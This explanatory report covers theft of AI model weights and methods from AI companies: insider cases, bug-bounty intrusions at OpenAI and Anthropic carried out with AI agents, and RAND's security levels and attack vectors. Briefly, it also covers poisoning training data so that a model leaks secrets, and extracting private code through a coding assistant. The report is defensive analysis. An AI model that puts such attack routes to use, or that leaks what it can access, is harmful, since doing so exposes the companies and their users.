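| Methods | OpenAI, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 | Press reports |
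| Methods and business information | OpenAI, 2026 | Recordings of meetings (alleged) | Staff found a hidden recorder |
| Code | OpenAI, 2026 | Access to internal code, which the intruders say they did not read | The intruders reported it |
| Code | Anthropic, 2026 | Source code of the Claude Code program | It was in public view |
| Business information | Anthropic, 2026 | Staff messages, salaries and customer contacts | Anthropic's monitoring and the intruders' report |

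### Weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files online. When a Mistral model leaked in early 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks seem to have come from people with permission to hold a copy, not from a break-in at either developer. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023, so the LLaMA leak probably made only a few months' difference.

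There was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and that still seems to be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions other breaches, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both had intruders or a suspected spy in 2026, and both say they have no sign that anyone took weights. However, the companies could have missed something, and they have reasons to play down a loss.

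### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom networking component. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. At trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

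The files Ding took could help someone build the machines that train an AI model, but they didn't include a model. A document from Zhisuan, a company he founded in China in 2023, advertised his experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Another Chinese company, Rongshu, had offered him a job as chief technology officer.

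Google became suspicious only in December 2023, about eighteen months after the first upload. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes what followed, based on court documents. Ding told an internal investigator that he had uploaded files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his company at an investor conference in China. Prosecutors also allege that he had a colleague scan his access badge to make it seem that he was in the office.

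Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024 and expanded the charges in 2025. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

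In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. He didn't apply to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, which may help explain why the application wasn't enough to uphold the counts.

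On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

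As late as October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried still described Ding as convicted of giving the material to China. His remaining convictions, for trade-secret theft, don't establish this, because prosecutors can prove that crime without showing that a foreign government was involved or that anyone else received the files.

### Messages and meetings at OpenAI

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. OpenAI says the hacker accessed only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Both accounts can be true, since staff may well discuss technical details in such channels. OpenAI did not announce the intrusion at the time, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024.

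The second OpenAI case began on 30 September 2026, when security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. OpenAI says it used AI to identify the employee responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

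National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Surveillance footage from 5 October allegedly shows him checking behind the television in a room he was not authorised to enter. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

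An indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. It does not charge him with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out. His lawyer noted after the arrest that prosecutors had not charged him with acting as a foreign agent. The lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and later argued that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government". Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

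In a later filing, on 23 November, prosecutors alleged far more than the indictment covers. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many of which involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets". The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* adds that he appeared to have uploaded some recordings to an online storage service. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

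The dates suggest that the recorder behind the television wasn't the only source of the recordings. Investigators believe someone put it there around 28 September, but prosecutors say the recordings were made throughout that month.

The evidence so far suggests Saudi involvement, but it doesn't show that anyone in the Saudi government asked for the recordings or received them. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors say the Saudi government booked one-way flights to Riyadh for him and his family for 12 October. Its consulate in Los Angeles later offered to pay his entire bail. A government might do much of this just to attract a talented engineer.

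Magistrate Judge Alex Tse granted Alfozan bail of $1 million on 24 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The next day, prosecutors filed a motion to return Alfozan to custody, which they were due to argue on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

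The public evidence was stronger in an older case. In 2022 a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, was found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. They have not publicly shown a similar exchange in Alfozan's case.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indications the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI could still have suffered a serious loss, because a recorded meeting can reveal a training method or a negotiating position.

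### Break-ins by security companies

Security startups carried out two more intrusions in 2026 while taking part in bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems.

On 25 July, researchers at Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through one of those accounts, into a large internal code repository. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that this took them less than 72 hours from finding the first flaw, which was in OpenAI's community forum. As proof, they submitted one harmless proposal to change the code. They say they then stopped without reading any of the code. *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500.

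OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. It also said the repository contains neither the weights nor all of the company's code, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. If Hacktron's account is right, OpenAI lost very little only because the researchers chose to stop. A spy could have read whatever that employee could. The researchers think they could also have reached emails and Slack messages through services connected to the accounts, though they didn't test this.

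Cathedral Systems, founded by former members of the US government's disbanded Department of Government Efficiency, reported its intrusion to Anthropic in early October. Cathedral says its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software from outside suppliers. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's leading models.

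Anthropic confirms the intrusion but says it was smaller than Cathedral claims. It says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but no source code or weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

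Neither company has made clear whether the Slack messages contained anything as valuable as a training method. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers, according to Inc. Russia. That seems fair even if Anthropic is right that the damage was limited, since the intruders got in without breaching software that Anthropic built itself.

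AI appears to have made both break-ins easier. Hacktron used Anthropic's own Claude models, in a version with fewer restrictions for authorised security researchers. It succeeded with a newer model after an older one had failed. Cathedral's agents succeeded after its researchers had tried for several days. But the agents may have had an easier target, because they got in through other companies' products, while the researchers had been attacking Anthropic's own software.

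### Accidents and departing employees

Companies sometimes reveal their own secrets by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, a programming assistant. The program runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on a server, so its code doesn't contain the model's weights. Competitors can still learn from the code how Anthropic gets useful work out of its models.

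Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The article in Mint mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and a similar lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against an engineer who had moved to OpenAI. These are allegations by companies that compete for the same staff, but they suggest that a developer's secrets are at least as likely to end up with a rival company as with a foreign government. However, such disputes are more likely than spying to become public.

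### Thefts that nobody has reported

Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Google took about eighteen months to catch an engineer who was pitching his own company to investors and having a colleague scan his badge. A trained intelligence officer would presumably be more careful. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, said in Axios' March 2024 article *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* that companies could hardly catch every insider without constantly watching their employees on camera. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless thieves and researchers who wanted credit for their discoveries.

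The absence of a confirmed theft of model weights proves little, because a theft may never become public. If each theft had a 30% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that three thefts all stayed secret would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the chance of exposure were 90%, it would be only 0.1%. Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, but it's probably higher for a criminal who posts a model online than for a government that keeps it secret.

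Companies that discover a theft may prefer not to announce it. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and news of a serious theft could lower their share price. Governments may also keep quiet to avoid revealing how they learned of a theft. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI did reach the newspapers, but only after more than a year.

Many of the claims that become public come from people who stand to gain from them. Prosecutors in the Ding case persuaded a jury of economic espionage and then lost those counts, so their unproven allegations against Alfozan should be treated with some caution. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* reports that Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has contracts with at least three US federal agencies. An alarming account of its break-in helps advertise those services. The account may still be true,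 and Anthropic confirmed its central fact.

Estimates of undetected spying deserve less trust. After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no evidence for that number. An anonymous Trump administration official reasoned that if a new startup could get into Anthropic, China was potentially not far behind. It is plausible that China has the ability, but this isn't evidence that it has done so.

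The public record is also lopsided, with nearly all of these cases involving US companies. This is partly because US courts publish their filings and US newspapers have sources inside the companies. Chinese developers have valuable secrets too, but if a US intelligence agency stole a Chinese developer's training methods, the developer might never find out, or might have good reasons not to announce it.

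## What would it take to keep model weights from being stolen?

The security startups that broke into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had fewer people, less money and less time than a foreign intelligence agency would have. How much protection weights need depends largely on who wants to steal them, and the best-known security standards let each company decide which attackers to prepare for.

### What general standards certify

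ISO/IEC 27001 mostly covers how a company makes security decisions. The company chooses which parts of its business to include, lists the risks to the information held there, and picks controls to reduce them, such as access rules, backups and staff training. It must justify leaving out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. An outside auditor then checks that the company does what it has written down. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks in between.

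The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is looser. It groups the results a security programme should achieve under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company can compare its current security with a target it sets itself, but NIST doesn't certify anyone.

A company could hold an ISO certificate that covers its customer service systems but not the computers it trains models on. Even a certificate that covers those computers shows only that the company manages its risks in a way it considers acceptable. Two developers could both pass the audit even if one lets a thousand researchers read the weights directly and the other lets only twenty.

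RAND accepts that flexible frameworks let companies fit security to their needs, but points out that companies can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. These differences matter little if a breach mainly hurts the company, but much more if it could endanger the public. With a fixed list of security measures, a company may complete the list and still overlook a danger specific to its systems.

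RAND's own scheme leans towards a fixed list and builds on existing government standards. Its third level includes the NIST rules for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information, and its fifth requires protection equivalent to what the US government uses for some of its most secret material.

### How RAND built its scale

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, first lists 38 possible ways to steal weights, or "attack vectors", in nine categories. RAND's researchers collected candidates from published sources and from interviews with 32 experts. They kept a candidate if they found evidence that it had worked in a real attack on a digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts told them of real cases that were not public.

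| Category | Routes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stolen, guessed or exposed logins |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or hidden backdoors in the system that checks identity |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings and less protected copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and copying a model through its answers |
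| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, signals that leak from equipment, and ways into isolated networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers' equipment, code and access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion and placing a spy in a job |

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a bribed engineer can steal the weights even if the company's software is flawless.

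RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, prompt software updates |
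| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | A few central copies, two-person approval, hardened interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
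| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

An engineer such as Linwei Ding, who already had access to the Google files he took, falls under OC3. SL2 isn't designed to stop him, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at SL2. The top states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations, so even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection.

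The scale lets companies and governments discuss the same threat when a company promises a level of protection in its frontier safety framework. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights uses the same attacker classes.

### What the probability estimates mean

To decide which defences each level needs, RAND asked the experts to rate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The ratings assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The researchers showed them draft scores, discussed these in workshops, and settled on a rough average. The researchers disregarded opinions that known attacks contradicted.

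In these scores, an attack counts as successful if it gets the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a high score doesn't mean the thief would probably get the model. Each score also describes a single operation. If one operation had a 10% chance of success, ten independent ones would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

Eight of the 38 attack routes scored 1 for all three weaker classes of attacker but higher for at least one of the two state classes. A company that plans only for criminals may overlook all eight.

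The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed about what states can do, especially with signals that leak from equipment and large stocks of "zero-days" (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, but outsiders can't check this. The scores for weak attackers therefore deserve more trust than those for strong ones.

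RAND generally assigned a defence against a particular route to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that route. It then adjusted the lists of defences with the experts, partly to add backup layers. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

### How the main measures work

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Researchers may copy a model to another server for an experiment, and a thief only has to find the worst-protected copy. At SL2, a company may still have untracked copies on its internal network. From SL3 onwards, staff can't make their own copies, and the weights stay in a few central places, on machines used only for work that is at least as secure.

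The company also has to limit who can use those copies. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts insisted on cutting access to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary, unjustified or impossible.

Two-person approval makes it harder for one employee to betray the company. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so a bribed engineer would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, because an intruder who controlled several employees' computers could otherwise propose a change and approve it overnight. Two-person approval doesn't work if the software lets one person override it.

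A hardened interface lets people use a model without reading its weights, for example by accepting only text and returning only text. Such interfaces are harder to design than they sound, because even a function that reveals only one weight at a time will reveal them all if someone calls it often enough. Until a company has secure tools for debugging models and studying their internals, it can confine that work to an isolated network.

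Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing protects them during use too. The encrypted weights enter a protected area of the chip, which decrypts them and runs only code that the company has checked and signed. That code returns the model's answer but never the weights. The chip can also prove its identity and what software it is running before anyone sends it the weights. An attacker who controls the rest of the computer should still be unable to read the weights.

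RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but it wasn't ready for routine use on AI chips in mid-2024 and still needs work. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted for their 2026 paper ranked it fourth in importance among AI security tasks, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, that some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor. The makers of commercial chips also don't claim to stop physical attacks on the hardware.

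Outside red teams test whether these defences work. The bug bounty programmes that Hacktron and Cathedral took part in are an SL2 measure. At SL3 the company hires an elite team, gives it the system's code and an employee's login, and pays for complicated attacks. The testers examine each layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system, so that the company doesn't rely on a second layer that nobody has tested. At SL4 the company also tests the weights' isolation by placing software next to them that keeps trying to send itself to the internet.

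An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world, so a thief has to carry the data out of the building or find a hidden channel. Spies have crossed air gaps, most famously with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. But Stuxnet was a small program that had to be brought in, and it is harder to get terabytes of model weights out.

Customers can't use a model on a fully isolated network. To solve this, RAND proposes a sealed device similar to the hardware modules that guard important encryption keys. It would hold the weights and return the model's answers, but its hardware could not output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Designers would have to work out, among other things, how several devices could share a model during training without creating a new way to extract it.

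### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief even after other defences have failed. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. A byte is eight bits, so the file contains 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy it is:

**Time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits per second**

Copying one terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. A security team would struggle to stop the faster copy in time, but it could well notice the slower one.

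A thief can shorten the wait by taking a compressed copy. RAND warns that models often perform decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, which halves the file here. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process each piece of text, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

| Speed limit | Full copy | 4-bit copy | A quarter of the 4-bit copy |
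|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 5 days | 28 hours |
| 0.0127 Mbit/s | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |

The last row applies RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows data totaling no more than 5% of the size of the weights to leave in a year. Because thieves may find further shortcuts, RAND advises companies to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

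Limits can also fail if an attacker combines several allowances. At SL3, RAND suggests that up to 50 researchers could each take out one gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to take out the 500-gigabyte 4-bit copy, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" over whether such limits work and what they cost. The 5% limit in the example allows only about 400 tokens per second, assuming four bytes per token. That might be enough for a small research team, but a popular chatbot produces far more text. A company could spread its customers over many protected servers, each with its own limit, but an intruder who controlled several servers could take a different piece of the model from each. Strict limits are therefore much better suited to a model that only the company uses than to one it sells to the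 public.

### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND outlined SL5 and concluded that no company could reach it in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable. Its members include security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart (2025), in her talk *Security*, said the aim was to give US companies the option of SL5 within three years. The draft standard, dated March 2026 and published in May, sets a target that by 2028 or 2029 a company should be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

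Companies can't put up a secure building or design a chip in six months, so Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on work that must start years ahead. They write their requirements as additions to a NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

Under the draft, a company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold only the weights and the software needed to use them. Each enclave has to fit within a single site. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

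The rooms follow US intelligence agencies' rules for handling secret information. They have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and normally no windows. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. Where the network connects two sites, the data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product would not by itself expose the data.

Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The company repeats their background checks every 13 months and restricts what they can do after they leave. Even people at the middle levels must report foreign contacts or disclose their travel.

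Secure chips may take the longest to get. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can keep their memory hidden from the rest of the computer, encrypt data sent to other chips, and resist tampering. Chip makers have to design these features in before production, so AI companies need to ask for them years in advance. Even then, some of the hardware might not be ready in time.

### The cost to productivity

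Thiergart and colleagues propose rules that would clearly slow research down, though they don't estimate how much money or time the rules would take. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. A researcher who wants to change one line must have the new version tested and signed first. Data from outside has to wait in a separate area for screening, even though current screening can't reliably catch a sophisticated attempt to poison a model's training.

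The single-site rule could be even more disruptive. Developers that train one model across several data centres need to move large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, they would have to do this on physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest exchanging updates between sites once a day.

Researchers can still use the rest of the isolated network, where the rules on new code are looser, for experiments that don't need direct access to the weights. An enclave can save bandwidth by sending out a model's final answer without the intermediate reasoning.

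The bigger drawback is commercial, because the public cannot use anything on the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more doing research than serving customers. A company that still needs to sell access to its best model would have to offer a weaker one instead or wait for something like RAND's sealed device, so it would probably be reluctant to adopt SL5 until its business had changed.

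Companies also don't have a finished standard yet. The draft leaves open how strict the data limit should be and whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance connection from a leading state. It lets a company's own security chief approve its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure how much assurance this provides.

### Can any company withstand a leading state?

RAND's experts disagreed widely. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others claimed no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself thought standard products and methods couldn't protect a company's internet-connected system from a determined, capable state, but it described measures that might work if companies developed them, probably with help from national security agencies.

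Pessimists can point out that intelligence agencies have lost secrets despite security clearances and large budgets. States can also reuse their tools, so one more attack may cost them much less than it would cost a newcomer. And private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues say companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to vet staff well enough. Gekker and colleagues likewise think no company can address threats from states on its own.

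A company's own government could be the hardest attacker to resist. RAND mostly assumes the thief is foreign and works in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

Model weights are in some ways easier to protect than most government secrets. An intelligence report is useful only if people read it, and anyone who reads it can remember or photograph it. Almost nobody needs to read a model's weights, which can take up a terabyte and are far too large to memorise. A physical limit on outgoing data also works against hackers of any skill, unless they get into the building or recruit the people who control the limit.

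The claim that no defence could significantly hinder a leading state therefore seems too strong for a model kept on an isolated network, though it is much more plausible for one that serves millions of customers over the internet. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody has built and tested a complete SL5 system.

Time may be the more immediate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The models that most need this protection would then be built before it is ready. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national "sprint" towards SL5.

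### What AI-driven hacking does to the 2024 estimates

RAND's scores described what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some of them might change substantially. AI has since become much better at hacking. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) traces AI's progress in finding software flaws. In summer 2024, an AI agent in a US government contest found and fixed a flaw in a widely used database. A year later, Google's system had found about 20 zero-days. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in a common hacking test. By then, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in their operations, and less skilled criminals were selling ransomware written by AI.

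Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He told a US congressional committee that these abilities fit a long trend and that established security practices still apply. Even if he is right about the trend, RAND's estimates may be out of date, because they don't account for progress since 2024.

AI probably changes RAND's scores most for attacks that used to need many skilled people. RAND rated attackers partly by the size of their teams, but ten people with good AI agents may now be able to do work that once took a hundred. If a crime syndicate can find zero-days in large numbers, an attack that once scored 1 for OC3 might now score 2 or more. Under RAND's method, SL3 would then have to include defences against that attack that were previously needed only at SL4. A company that met the 2024 benchmark for SL3 might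 no longer be safe from the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI fits this pattern, since it succeeded only with a newer Claude model. However, it didn't reach any weights, so it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI protects them.

Other attacks depend less on technical skill. An AI agent can help a spy choose whom to bribe, but someone still has to accept the money, and a state's power to tap cables or detain an employee's relatives doesn't come from software. AI should therefore narrow the gap RAND describes between criminals and states more for hacking than for spying in person.

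Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems, write patches and sort through alarms. But an attacker may need only one important patch to be missing, which makes measures that don't depend on flawless software, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, more valuable.

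## How can a model's methods and skills be copied without its weights, and what stops it?

A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights by years, but it does almost nothing to protect an idea. A 500-word description of a training method takes up about 3,000 bytes, which could be sent out in two seconds even under RAND's example limit for SL4, and an employee could also remember the method.

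### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight is harder to protect if it is short, if many employees need it for their work, if it exists in several forms, or if outsiders can infer it from the finished product. For example, competitors could easily notice the idea of a reasoning model, while a subtle change to training may be undetectable from outside the company. The researchers see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard.

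The same method may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories. Securing the code doesn't protect the document, and an inventor can still disclose the method even if both are secure.

The researchers' July 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's earlier list of 38 for weights. The four categories that cover ordinary hacking shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while the category for eavesdropping and unusual network access grows from three to nine. These counts depend partly on how finely the researchers divide each kind of attack, but a hidden microphone is clearly more useful for stealing a method than for stealing a terabyte of weights.

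Six of the vectors are new:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Most of these are old spying techniques. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans didn't find until 1952. The recorder behind OpenAI's television was a cruder use of the same technique.

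The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about intelligence gathered through people, including employees who give secrets away without meaning to. They also thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because doing so depends more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

A company's own AI tools are another weakness, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees code from projects they aren't allowed to see. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let attackers extract source code from other people's private repositories.

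### Five levels of protection

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same scale of attackers as its levels for weights, SL1 to SL5. Each ISL adds to the one below it and to the matching SL. A company can still choose different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 and ISL2, if it thinks spies mainly want the weights. RAND leaves companies to decide which insights to protect.

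To illustrate the levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company where one team has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the savings depend on the training data. If the company has no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read.

| Level | Main additions | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
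|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Her manager asks the team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments, labelled documents, background checks, monitoring of behaviour | Someone in the other compartment writes a summary without the techniques, and software logs the transfer |
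| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, limits on travel, review of publications, searches at exits | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances, isolated buildings, no remote work, possibly on-site housing | A separate office passes on her request, and staff carry the summary over on a storage device under a two-person rule |

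An attacker who steals one employee's login can read every team's insights at ISL1, but only one team's material at ISL2. At ISL4, even an attacker with full control of one team's servers would not get the recipe, because the other team uses different encryption keys. At ISL5, a spy agency would have to run a separate operation against each compartment.

Defence contractors already work under rules similar to ISL3. Reaching the two highest levels would probably require government help, and the buildings and clearances for ISL5 can take years to arrange.

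These levels are expert judgements, since nobody has tested them against real spies. Twenty specialists took part in the main workshop, and their yes-or-no ratings became scores from 1 to 5. The published breakdown lists several experts in security engineering, hardware and human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better qualified to judge how spies work than how much the defences would hinder research.

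### Counter-espionage in practice

At ISL3, a company runs background checks on applicants for sensitive jobs. At ISL5, only people with a government clearance or equivalent may see the most sensitive insights. But a capable state can train someone for years before they apply, and a loyal employee can change sides later. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen both spied on the US while working for its government, Montes for ideological reasons and Hanssen for money. Dividing information into compartments is useful partly because it limits what such a person can take.

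Staff training is meant to prevent unintended leaks. AI researchers are used to discussing technical problems openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. A spy who poses as a fellow researcher at a conference dinner can exploit both. Training teaches staff to recognise such approaches, and the document labels at ISL3 make it clearer which details to keep secret.

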